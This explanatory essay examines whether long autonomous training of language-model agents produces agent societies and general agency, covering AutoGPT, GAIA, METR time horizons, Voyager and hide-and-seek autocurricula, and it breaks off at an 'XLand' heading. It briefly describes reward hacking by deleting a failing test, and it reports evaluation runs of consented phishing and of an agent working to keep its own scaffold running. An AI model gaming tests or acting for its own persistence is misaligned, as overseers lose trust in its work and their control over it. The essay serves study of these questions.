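# Can long autonomous training of language-model agents produce societies of agents and general agency?

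## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works towards a goal by repeatedly taking an action and using the result to choose the next one. Programmers already use such agents to write and repair software. Since 2023, researchers and forum writers have argued about what training could enable these agents to do. The most ambitious view is that agents that practise for long enough, in enough different settings and with little supervision, would become capable of almost any task. Many of them running together would organise themselves into societies, and AI capabilities would suddenly jump as a result of this training.

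That view runs four claims together:

1. Long autonomous training in varied environments makes language models into competent general agents, meaning agents that can pursue goals over many steps in kinds of environment they did not train on.
2. Many such agents, running together, form societies that nobody designed.
3. This agency amounts to general intelligence, or leads to it.
4. It makes a rapid takeoff more likely, that is, a passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI within months or less.

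Each of these can be true while the next is false. For example, a group of agents can be competent without being a society. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set sixteen instances of the model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on one shared codebase with minimal supervision. Over two weeks, at a cost of about $20,000, they reportedly produced a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. This is impressive group programming, but it is weak evidence about societies because the compiler would look the same whether or not the instances had developed any customs of their own.

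Societies can exist without general intelligence. In the discussion under *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, a 2020 post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, a reader summarized his argument with the example of elephants. They are long-lived social mammals with huge brains and the ability to manipulate objects, and their surroundings were not so different from those of early humans, yet they did not evolve human-level intelligence. A reply noted that this proves little, since whichever species evolved such intelligence first would be the one asking the question. The argument needs the stronger premise that elephants would not go on to evolve it.

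A single system may also have either agency or intelligence without the other. In AXRP's podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo's marks of generality included learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations and acting coherently over weeks or months. An agent that had practised enough on similar work could act coherently for that long without being able to learn new tasks quickly. Ngo thinks the marks are connected, because memorised rules of thumb stop working when tasks are long or settings vary. This is a fairly weak reason to expect agency to come with intelligence.

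General intelligence might arrive and then improve slowly if each further gain required another expensive training run and another data centre. A sharp takeoff could also come from a different kind of AI, as Steven Byrnes expects in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models will never get that far.

### Where the idea came from

Much of the argument goes back to the spring of 2023 and AutoGPT, a program that let the language model GPT-4 set its own tasks and work through them. Seth Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew differing replies. One reader pointed to a new paper in which GPT-4 could search the internet, run code and control a robotic chemistry lab, and synthesised chemicals on request. The reader doubted that anyone could still deny this was artificial general intelligence (AGI). Another had watched an AutoGPT agent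 meander around its goal, and took the failure as some evidence that the whole approach would not work.

In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger thezvi wanted people to build weak agents early so that stronger ones would arrive gradually and with some warning. A commenter on the post wrote that once AutoGPT pruned its useless actions better and costs came down, the result would probably be "a full-on AGI".

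Most of this concerned programs wrapped around an existing model. *The agency overhang*, another LessWrong post from the months after GPT-4's release, came closer to the claim about training. It described models as poor at carrying out long plans, even though GPT-4 was superhuman along several dimensions at what it could do quickly. It suggested that this gap might close fast, through either the right training environment or better software around the model. But the author knew of nobody who had yet fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to act more coherently inside such software, so the training route was still speculative in 2023. The idea of a society appeared mostly in stories such as *Agentic mess*, a scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum in which programs like AutoGPT grow into a network of specialised agents.

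The hope that groups of agents would make each other clever is older. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argued that an agent becomes only as clever as its environment demands. Researchers had to build each new environment by hand, which they called the "problem problem". They give the example of a solitary player who places black stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player discovers that the best answer is to line the edge of the board, there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the puzzle becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. More generally, when several learners share a world, each one's new strategy changes the problem the others face. The group then generates its own sequence of challenges, called an autocurriculum.

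Ngo raised a similar worry in a 2020 post. Training on chess, Go and StarCraft had produced systems that were each good at only one game, although each game had seemed to require general intelligence. He argued that environments which straightforwardly reward general intelligence might be rare, and he named multi-agent autocurricula among the features that might help. In the discussion, he also granted that the language model GPT-3 had moved him towards thinking the environment mattered less than he had supposed. The present claim combines the two ideas. Human text gives the agents a broad start, and supporters expect training in varied environments, some of them full of other agents, to develop it into general agency.

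### An agent fixes a bug

Suppose a calendar program skips 29 February in leap years, and someone asks an agent to fix it.

The agent is built around a language model. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (often a word or part of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, determine these probabilities. Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the weights so that the model predicts a large body of mostly human-written text. Formally, it raises the sum of log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over that text, where θ is the weights and x_t is the t-th token. After pretraining alone, a model can continue the calendar's source code plausibly, because its training text contained a lot of code and many discussions of leap years, but it cannot open a file or run anything.

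To do that, the model needs a scaffold, the program around it that supplies the loop, tools, memory and prompts. The scaffold gives the model the bug report and a list of commands it may use. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, pastes the result into the text and prompts the model for the next step. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold a "harness" and defines an agentic language model as the model plus the harness. In the calendar case, the agent reads the date function, runs the program's tests, sees one fail, edits a line, runs the tests again and stops when they pass.

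The environment consists of the files, the tests and the machine they are stored on. It receives the agent's actions, returns observations and, in training, gives a reward. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the bug report to the moment the agent stops.

Reinforcement learning uses rollouts to change the weights. If the agent tries to fix the leap-year bug eight times and passes the tests twice, earning 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure, its average reward is 0.25. One common method scores each attempt by subtracting this average from its reward, which gives +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. It then shifts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to take the actions in the successful attempts and less likely to take those in the failures. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the bug. This is why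 the supply of suitably difficult environments matters so much.

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely, whether or not a person would have written them. An agent that deletes the failing test gets the same reward of 1 as an agent that repairs the calendar. Researchers call deleting the test reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

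Training like this is autonomous because tests determine the reward and no person has to read the attempts. People still build the environments, choose the reward and decide when to stop. Agents can also be changed without reward. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a project in which small software agents receive no learning signal, change only by mutation and are selected by survival.

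### Three ways an agent can improve

Six months later, the agent fixes date bugs twice as fast. There are at least three largely unrelated explanations.

The agent's weights may have changed because a company ran reinforcement learning on thousands of other bugs. The improvement is then in the model itself, so it should show up in a codebase the agent has never seen, with an empty memory, and perhaps in a different scaffold.

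The weights may instead have stayed frozen while the agent accumulated notes and tools in a folder. After the first repair, it wrote down where the date functions are and which command runs the tests, and it saved a script that checks every leap year in a century. Deleting the folder removes the gain, and giving it to another copy of the model improves that copy immediately, without any training. The notes help with this calendar program but may not help with a payroll system.

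It is also possible that an engineer redesigned the scaffold, so that the agent must now run the tests before it may declare the job finished. Model and notes are the same as before, and the improvement is largely the engineer's. (A model can propose changes to its own scaffold as well. People were already trying this with AutoGPT in 2023.)

Ordinary definitions don't separate changes to a model's weights, its notes and its scaffold. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt their "action policy", which could cover a change of weights or a new line in a notes file. They also describe a shift in the field from learning during training towards learning at inference time, when someone is using the model. This makes the distinction more important, because a new product may come with new weights, a new memory system and a new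 scaffold all at once. Researchers can tell their effects apart by changing one and holding the others fixed, for example by emptying the notes, putting the old model in the new scaffold, or putting the new model in the old one.

The claim about long training concerns changes to a model's weights, not to the scaffolding around it. According to *The agency overhang*, AutoGPT's model had not, as far as was known, been trained for the job, so AutoGPT's failures are weak evidence against the claim. An impressive simulated village of frozen models is also weak evidence for it, because the models' weights don't change. Improvements from scaffolding can become improvements in the weights, for instance when a company records what a well-scaffolded agent did and trains the next model on the recordings. But showing that this has happened requires running that training and then testing the new model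 without the original scaffolding.

### Five tests of a society

People use the word "society" loosely. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich introduces the AI Village, a project that began with four agents, by asking what would happen "if we created an AI society". The agents had a shared goal, memory files, a virtual computer each and a group chat. It is unclear whether this made them a society or only participants in a meeting.

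A hundred agents might instead maintain the calendar program for a year, with new agents replacing old ones. Five tests would help decide whether the agents are a society.

1. Members change in response to each other. An agent that writes clearer bug reports because a colleague kept misreading the old ones passes. Agents that take jobs off a common list and otherwise ignore one another fail. The natural comparison is the same agent working alone for the same length of time.

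2. Norms or conventions last. Perhaps every agent comes to begin the title of a change with the name of the affected file, though no instruction asked for it. This counts if newcomers pick the habit up and it survives well beyond the exchange that started it. It is most convincing where some other convention would have worked just as well.

3. Labour is divided. Some agents write tests and others repair code, and the group does better for it. Leibo and colleagues give the example of insect colonies, where colonies that cooperate better internally, for instance by dividing up reproduction, are more likely to beat their rivals. If a programmer wrote "you are the tester" into a prompt, the programmer divided the labour.

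4. Institutions outlast their members. An institution, for Leibo and colleagues, is a system of rules, norms or beliefs that sets the "rules of the game" for a group. A rule that no change goes in without a second agent's review would qualify if it still held after every agent that began it had gone. Upkeep is the hard part. Reviewing takes time and each member would rather leave it to the others, so a rule that solves one problem of cooperation creates another. Paolo, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *TerraLingua*, built a simulated world that bears on this test, with agents of limited lifespan and artifacts that persist after them.

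5. Knowledge accumulates. Later agents can fix bugs that earlier ones could not, because of what the earlier ones left behind. A growing pile of notes is not enough, and neither is constant change. Leibo and colleagues warn that learners can chase each other in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy loses to the next and forgotten ones return. They credit the exceptionally long cultural memory of humans with breaking such cycles, and they cite work suggesting that larger populations are less likely to lose a skill when, say, a single master artisan dies.

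A population can pass some of these tests and fail others. Ant colonies, for example, divide labour well but build up very little knowledge. It seems more useful to ask how many tests a group of agents passes, and for how long, than to argue over whether it counts as a society. Even passing all five would not show that training was the cause, since frozen models with a shared folder of notes could in principle do the same.

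### Emergence and replay

The society claim is about societies "that nobody designed", which are usually called emergent. A behaviour is emergent if it appears without anyone specifying it in the prompt, the tools or the reward. The review rule, for example, is emergent if the agents adopted it unprompted, but not if the scaffold rejects unreviewed changes.

The definition doesn't cover pretraining, which leaves a large gap for language models. Human text is full of code reviews, office rotas, elections and gossip. A model that has learned to predict such text may produce a review rule because programmers in its training text do the same. The replay explanation is that the agents reproduce social behaviour people have already described, and their interaction adds little. It is a serious alternative whenever the agents started from human text.

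The two explanations predict different things, at least roughly. If the agents are only replaying human text, their institutions should look familiar and appear before the agents have had any experience that could have taught them. A single model, asked how a hundred programmers would organise themselves, should describe much the same arrangement. If the agents are adapting to each other, separate runs should develop different conventions, and changing what earns reward should change the rules the group keeps. A working custom with no human precedent, perhaps one that only makes sense for workers who can copy themselves, would be even stronger evidence of adaptation. Agents that learn from scratch, without human text, are a useful comparison because they have none to replay, though they also start without the language and general knowledge that make language-model agents interesting.

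Replayed behaviour can be useful. Agents can still catch bugs with a copied review rule, and people get most of their customs from earlier people. Whether behaviour is replayed matters more for forecasts, because copying can take agents only about as far as the institutions humans have written down. Anyone who expects them to go further needs evidence other than replayed behaviour.

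## What did AutoGPT and similar programs show?

AutoGPT and BabyAGI appeared within days of each other in the spring of 2023. Both ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop without changing its weights, so whatever they achieved came from the released model, the loop and the notes that accumulated during a run. This makes them a fairly direct test of what a frozen model could do as an agent at the time.

### How the loop worked

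Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, put AutoGPT online on 30 March 2023. Suppose a user wants a report on the best headphones for under $200, which is close to something an early user tried. A run goes roughly like this:

1. Goal. The user types in a name and a role for the agent and up to five goals, such as "compare five pairs" and "save a summary to a file". After this the agent is supposed to need no more help.
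2. Task list. GPT-4 breaks the goals into smaller tasks: find reviews, note prices, write the comparison.
3. Action. GPT-4 picks one command from a list that the scaffold offers, for example a web search for headphone reviews.
4. Result. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text that GPT-4 will see next.
5. Memory. The scaffold also saves results outside the prompt, because GPT-4 could read only a limited amount of text at once. A common method was a vector database, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers so that a program can later look up the pieces closest in meaning to the current task.
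6. Next action. GPT-4 sees the goals, the recent steps and whatever the memory returned, and chooses again. This continues until it declares the job finished or the user stops paying.

At each step the model also wrote notes to itself. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) describes these as a monologue under four headings: "Thoughts", "Reasoning", "Plan" and "Criticism". The same model wrote both the plan and the criticism, so if GPT-4 missed a mistake while planning, it might well miss it again. The loop was also expensive. At $0.03 per thousand input tokens, a 6,000-token prompt cost 18 cents, and fifty such steps cost $9, not counting the model's output.

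BabyAGI was built around a task list. Belcic and Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* describes a loop of creating tasks, carrying them out and putting them in order. The program took the first task off the list, had the model answer it, stored the answer, asked the model what new tasks followed from that answer, and sorted the list again. The README of *babyagi*, the program's code repository, calls this an infinite loop.

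BabyAGI's creator, Yohei Nakajima, was a venture capitalist who had first wanted to automate an entire start-up. The first version of BabyAGI did not act on its answers. If the task was "find reviews", GPT-4 wrote something about reviews and the program saved the text as the result. Other developers soon made versions that could act on the internet. A README under Nakajima's user name describes the script as 140 lines long, 105 of them code, and includes a note that he did not mean to imply that it was AGI.

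### What people claimed, and what the programs achieved

In April 2023, some people made large claims about what these programs could do. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, wrote that a user could have BabyAGI plan and run a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or create and run a content marketing business. People were posting videos of agents finding sales leads, researching products and debugging software. But Kahn also wrote that BabyAGI was "definitely not AGI", and the investor Nathan Benaich told him that a lot would depend on how robust the agents were once many people gave them unusual tasks. A video of one successful run is very little evidence of that robustness.

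*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) gave a better idea of what these programs could do. This benchmark for AI assistants has 466 questions that are tedious for people but not conceptually hard. One asks for the number of patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, as listed on a US government website. Level 1 questions usually take no more than five steps, Level 2 questions roughly five to ten, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. Each question has a single short answer, so a program can grade it.

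| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person picked | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

AutoGPT's scores work out to about 22 correct answers out of 466, only one of them above Level 1. GPT-4 without any tools got about 20. The loop, web access and memory therefore added almost nothing overall, and they seem to have lowered the score on Level 2. AutoGPT averaged 7.6 minutes on a Level 1 question, slightly longer than a person. Mialon and colleagues call its results disappointing even on Level 1, which is a harsher judgment than their own numbers support, and suggest that the way AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 may have caused them. One of them worked at AutoGPT, so hostility to the program is unlikely to explain the low scores.

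The plugin row gives GPT-4's results with plugins, which were add-ons that let it browse, calculate or read files. A person chose the plugins to suit each question. With this help, GPT-4 answered about three times as many questions as it did in AutoGPT. The comparison is inexact because the tools differed and the plugins kept changing, but it suggests that GPT-4 was capable of more than it achieved in AutoGPT.

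*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports a second test, which used longer and messier tasks. Researchers at ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. They gave each agent twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to fine-tuning another language model. The agents completed the task in 9 of the 48 runs. All four agents failed eight of the tasks, including creating a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

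The individual runs are more informative than the total. In one, an agent had to obtain a student's university password by phishing, with the student's consent. Over more than a hundred actions, it researched a different person with the same name, wrote an email based on that person's interests, built an unconvincing fake login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong element on a web-hosting site. In another run, an agent had to make sure that its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It guessed incorrectly where the program was stored, then issued a command to stop it as a test. The command would have shut the agent down if the real program had been on that machine.

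Some failures came from poor communication between agents, which would have been an obstacle to building societies of them in 2023. Three of the four agents could hand a subtask to a fresh copy of the model, which could not see what its parent had done. The parent often left out essential information such as account passwords, apparently without accounting for the fact that the copy did not have it.

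### Why long tasks failed

The usual explanation is that errors compound, so an agent that looks competent at each step can still nearly always fail at a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. Over 50 steps, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 8% of attempts, compared with 61% at 99% per step and 95% at 99.9%.

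The same calculation implies that small improvements in reliability have large effects. At 95% reliability per step, the chance of success falls to one half after about 13 steps. At 99% it does so after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after about 690. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent handle tasks roughly ten times as long. Someone who tested it only on 50-step tasks would see it go from almost always failing to mostly succeeding, and might conclude that it had gained a new ability.

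The calculation leaves out several things, most importantly that an agent can recover from most wrong steps if it notices them. If an agent errs on 5% of its steps but notices and repairs four out of five errors, only 1% of its steps do lasting damage. Its chance of finishing 50 steps is then back up to 61%, ignoring the time that repairs take. People seem to recover from errors this way. The hardest GAIA questions took them more than twice as long as the easiest ones, yet their scores fell by less than seven percentage points.

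Errors also aren't independent. Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents could recover from some mistakes, especially when an error message explained what had gone wrong. But the agents often misread the cause. They might decide that a password was invalid when the code had a bug, and then try to fix the wrong problem. For one of the agents, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended in a repetitive loop. An agent in a loop does not have an independent 95% chance at every step, because it keeps making the same choice from nearly the same text. The limited prompt made this worse in the simplest agent. Its scaffold dropped the earliest actions when the text grew too long, so the agent could lose the record of what it had already tried.

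Other errors gave the agent no sign that anything was wrong. One agent had to find two new employees of a company and invented their names and email addresses. The program did not catch this, because an invented address looks the same as a real one until someone writes to it. Some tasks also include a step that the agent cannot do, such as getting past a website's security check, so its reliability on the other steps hardly matters.

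The formula is best read as explaining why long tasks are hard for an agent that cannot repair its mistakes. The records of 2023 suggest that poor recovery from mistakes was at least as big a problem as the number of mistakes. This matters for the claim about training because practice might plausibly teach an agent to notice a failure and try something else.

### The same loop with a different model

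An AutoGPT-style loop worked much better with a stronger model inside it, which suggests that the loop was not the main fault. Yang and colleagues ran the same loop with different models on tests including ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores in which an agent might have to heat a mug and put it on the countertop. Over 134 games, GPT-4 succeeded in 48.5%, Claude in 8.2% and GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, in 7.5%. Vicuna, a small open model, succeeded in none. A specialised program that had learned from expert demonstrations succeeded in 30.6%, and it was allowed more steps.

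That is a sixfold difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using the same loop. Yang and colleagues noticed that the weaker models had trouble with steps the instructions left out, such as how to heat a mug. They also thought more worked examples in the prompt would have helped, so the gap may partly reflect how much guidance each model needed.

The difference was smaller in WebShop, a copy of an online shop with over a million real products. On 50 shopping requests, GPT-4 bought exactly the right item 24% of the time, Claude 14% and GPT-3.5 12%. Vicuna again scored zero, this time because it could not write commands in the required format. GPT-4 made a purchase in 68% of cases and about a third of those purchases were right, while GPT-3.5 made one in 86% of cases and was right about one time in seven. A user would probably prefer an agent that sometimes gives up to one that orders the wrong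 item.

Kinniment and colleagues compared a pre-release version of GPT-4 with the released model, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless. In nearly the same scaffold, the released model completed a few more tasks. Since the further training was not aimed at autonomous tasks of this kind, this is weak evidence that ordinary training to be a good assistant can make a better agent. However, the comparison covered only twelve tasks, and the earlier version had to work with a shorter prompt.

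### The same model with a different scaffold

The reverse experiment came from Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft better and better tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent that used GPT-4 through its public interface, with no access to the weights. Voyager worked in a cycle:

- The scaffold showed GPT-4 the agent's possessions and surroundings, along with its past successes and failures, and asked for a suitable next task.
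- GPT-4 wrote a short program to do the task, for example to craft a stone shovel.
- The game ran the program and returned feedback, such as a message that the agent needed two more planks. GPT-4 revised the program, for up to four rounds.
- A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, the scaffold saved the program in a skill library under a description of what it did.
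- For later tasks, the scaffold looked up the five most relevant skills, and new programs could build on them.

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt AutoGPT to play Minecraft. Voyager made its first wooden tool after an average of 6 rounds of prompting, and AutoGPT after 92. For iron tools, the averages were 21 and 135. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of its three runs, and AutoGPT never made one. The averages cover only three runs, and AutoGPT's results varied widely. Wang's team was also comparing AutoGPT with its own agent, and Richards had not designed AutoGPT for games. But these problems don't easily explain such a wide gap, and because both agents used GPT-4, the gap is entirely a difference between scaffolds.

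In ablations, Wang and colleagues removed or replaced one part of Voyager at a time to see where the gain came from. When they put the tasks in random order, Voyager found 93% fewer different items. Without the instance that checked for success, it found 73% fewer. Without the skill library, it began well and then levelled off. When GPT-4 wrote the programs, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as when GPT-3.5 wrote them. So the model and the scaffold each made a several-fold difference within a single experiment.

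Voyager's skill library looks most like learning, and the final test was designed to examine it. Wang and colleagues put the agents in a new world with empty inventories and gave them four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts. Without its library, it still succeeded in eleven but needed roughly 1.3 to 1.9 times as many rounds of prompting, depending on the task. AutoGPT failed all twelve attempts on its own but succeeded in four when given Voyager's library.

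Like the calendar agent's folder of notes, the library helped another agent immediately, without any training. At least on these tasks, it seems to have saved time more than it extended what the agent could do. Much of the competence was already in GPT-4, which had learned in pretraining what a sensible Minecraft player does next, though it sometimes proposed crafting a copper sword, which did not exist in the game. Voyager also sent its commands through software that turned a call such as "mine this block" into movements, so neither the model nor the library had to process images or control individual movements.

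Yang and colleagues tried a much smaller change. At each step they showed the model suggestions from the specialised program that had learned from demonstrations, and the model decided whether to follow them. With five suggestions per step, GPT-4's success in the online shop rose from 24% to 32%, which is four more correct purchases out of 50. With one suggestion per step in the household simulation, GPT-4 improved by three points and GPT-3.5 did worse. This kind of addition to a scaffold may help only a model that can tell good advice from bad.

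### What changed after 2023

Agents improved a great deal. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 newer models on GAIA's 165 public questions, in two scaffolds. The best combination, Claude Opus 4 in a general-purpose scaffold, scored 64.8%. Less than two years earlier, AutoGPT had scored about 5% on the full set. The answers to the public questions are published, so some may have leaked into the newer models' training data, but leaks are unlikely to account for most of such a large rise.

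The scaffold still made some difference. Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% in the other scaffold, a gap of twelve questions, at about two and a half times the cost. But the two runs also used different settings for how much the model reasoned before acting, and this setting alone can affect the score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 56.4% to 64.2% in the same scaffold when set to reason more. These gaps are modest compared with those in Minecraft. Perhaps stronger models need less help from their scaffolds, or perhaps the designers of both scaffolds had already applied the lessons of 2023.

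METR, formerly ARC Evals, tracks progress by estimating each model's time horizon, the length of task at which its success rate falls to 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take, and most of the tasks involve software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour, GPT-5 at just over three and a half hours and Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over five hours. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

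In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that its current tasks do not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It also described the figures it published in June as not robust.

A rise from three and a half minutes to 16 hours is a factor of about 270. If agents made errors they failed to repair at a constant rate, that rate would have had to fall by the same factor. On this crude assumption, a model that finishes 16-hour tasks half the time would finish 99% of tasks only if they took about 14 minutes or less, so "16 hours" would not mean two days of dependable work.

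### Was the loop or the model at fault?

People drew opposite lessons from AutoGPT at the time. One LessWrong reader who had watched an agent meander around its goal thought the whole approach might not work. On that view, AutoGPT failed because language models cannot be agents, since they produce plausible text and a plausible next step may not bring them closer to a goal.

The general claim that a language model in a loop cannot be an agent now looks wrong. The agents of 2025 and 2026 are still language models that choose an action, see the result and choose again, and they do work that AutoGPT could not. GPT-4 also completed nearly half of the household chores in a simple loop and made iron tools in Minecraft, though nobody is known to have trained it for either. This counts against a better argument, that the newer models are different in kind because companies have trained them to act,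 while the models that failed in 2023 had only learned to predict text and answer questions. That argument would fit the claim about long training well, but GPT-4 could already act as an agent, though a poor one over long stretches.

The other reading, that the loop was adequate and the model was not, seems right about the basic cycle but not about AutoGPT as people ran it in April 2023. Later agents still use the basic cycle, and the results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggest that GPT-4 was too unreliable to run it for long. But AutoGPT's way of planning and remembering also seems to have wasted some of GPT-4's ability. Voyager got far more out of the same model by checking its work and choosing tasks of the right difficulty, and GPT-4's score on GAIA tripled when a person picked its plugins.

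Running a current model in the unmodified AutoGPT of 2023 on the same questions would make this much clearer. Mialon and colleagues recorded the exact version they tested, so the experiment should be possible. If the old scaffold performed almost as well as a modern one, the second reading would be nearly right. If it still got stuck in loops, scaffolding would deserve more credit for later progress than it usually gets.

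Even a clear win for the model would not show that long training as an agent caused it. Between GPT-4 and the models of 2026, companies added reinforcement learning on agent tasks, but they also changed the pretraining data, model size, the amount of text a model can read at once and the time it spends reasoning. Several of these changes can make a model a better agent without training it as one. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 in the household simulation at a time when *The agency overhang* reported no known case of anyone training a model to work in such a scaffold.

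In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues expected that further training could produce much more competent agents, and warned that their results set no upper limit on what the same models might do after such training. The longer time horizons are consistent with that expectation, but better pretraining alone could also have produced them. To show that agent training contributed, researchers would need to give it to only one of two copies of a model, then compare both in the same scaffold on tasks neither has seen.

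## What did agents trained from scratch in simulated worlds learn?

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained agents in simulated worlds, starting from random weights and using no human text. The agents' abilities therefore came from reinforcement learning and from the way people had built the worlds. These experiments are still the most direct tests of the claim that long training in varied environments produces general agents, because pretraining can't explain the results.

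### Why the environment might matter so much

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that an agent has already tried, and an agent almost never produces a complicated useful behaviour by chance. In their autocurriculum argument, Leibo and colleagues propose a way around this problem. They distinguish what an agent is trying to do from the small movements that carry it out. When an opponent changes strategy, the agent's old movements stop earning reward, so it has to learn new ones without being rewarded for exploring. They call this "exploration by exploitation".

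In self-play, an agent trains against earlier versions of itself, which are opponents of about the right difficulty. Successful programs keep a large and varied stock of these opponents so that training doesn't keep cycling through the same strategies. But Leibo and colleagues asked whether autocurricula would generate enough variety to solve the problem of building environments, and answered "Perhaps not".

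Richard Ngo's *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* contrasts two hypotheses about where training leads. On the "easy paths hypothesis", training leads to general intelligence in many environments. On the "hard paths hypothesis", such environments are rare, even among large collections of separate tasks. Training could miss a general agent even if that agent would be the best possible player of some game, because training adjusts a network's weights in whichever direction improves performance fastest, and that direction may lead to narrow tricks.

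Ngo supports the second hypothesis with a thought experiment in which each animal species gets as many neurons as a human, with no added weight or energy use, and its brain then evolves for a hundred million years. He expects most species would gain skills useful in their own surroundings but never reach advanced mathematics. This is an intuition, not evidence, and he admits that his list of what pushed humans towards general intelligence (such as cooking, teaching and dexterous fingers) is incomplete.

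One commenter objected that the lack of a simulator had never been what kept researchers from solving Go, and that they still had plenty of unsolved games. Ngo replied by asking whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. The commenter seems right about research in 2020, but Ngo's question is the relevant one for long training runs.

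### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tested how much agents could learn by competing in a single game, hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around an arena with walls, boxes and two ramps. They can grab objects and lock them so that only their own team can unlock them. An episode lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and neither team receives a reward. After that, the hiders get +1 at each step if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far, so agents are not directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps.

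| Strategy | Episodes before it appeared (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run | from early in training |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps away and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" on boxes to the forts | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | later still |

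The totals are rough. In a separate measurement of the standard set-up, the hiders needed 132 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to learn to lock the ramps away.

Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after that. But the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box, grab the box beneath them and push themselves along, because the simulator let agents apply force to themselves whether or not they touched the ground. The strategy was inventive, but it also exploited a flaw in the simulator. Agents trained for this long seem to find whatever strategies the environment permits, including ones its designers didn't intend.

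The sequence is good evidence for autocurricula, because a ramp is no use to a seeker until hiders build forts, and nobody had to plan that order. A comparison with curiosity strengthens the case. Baker and colleagues trained other agents by rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes a lot when the researchers measured unfamiliarity only by the boxes' positions, but much less when they measured it by everything an agent could observe. Competition led agents to use the boxes without anyone singling out the boxes in advance.

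But the arena needed careful design. Fewer strategies appeared when there was less random variation between episodes. Changing how the locks worked could greatly lengthen training, and agents never learned to defend the ramps in runs that used too little experience per update. Baker and colleagues also thought the game probably had no strategies beyond the six.

The researchers then trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each of five new tasks with the same controls and kinds of object. For comparison, they also trained curiosity-trained agents and agents starting from random weights on each task. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at keeping track of boxes that had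 gone behind a wall.

On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than agents with no earlier training. This is the most damaging result, because the hiders had practised building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse some of what they had learned to notice, but that their skills were too closely tied to the original game to transfer to a new one.

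### XLand

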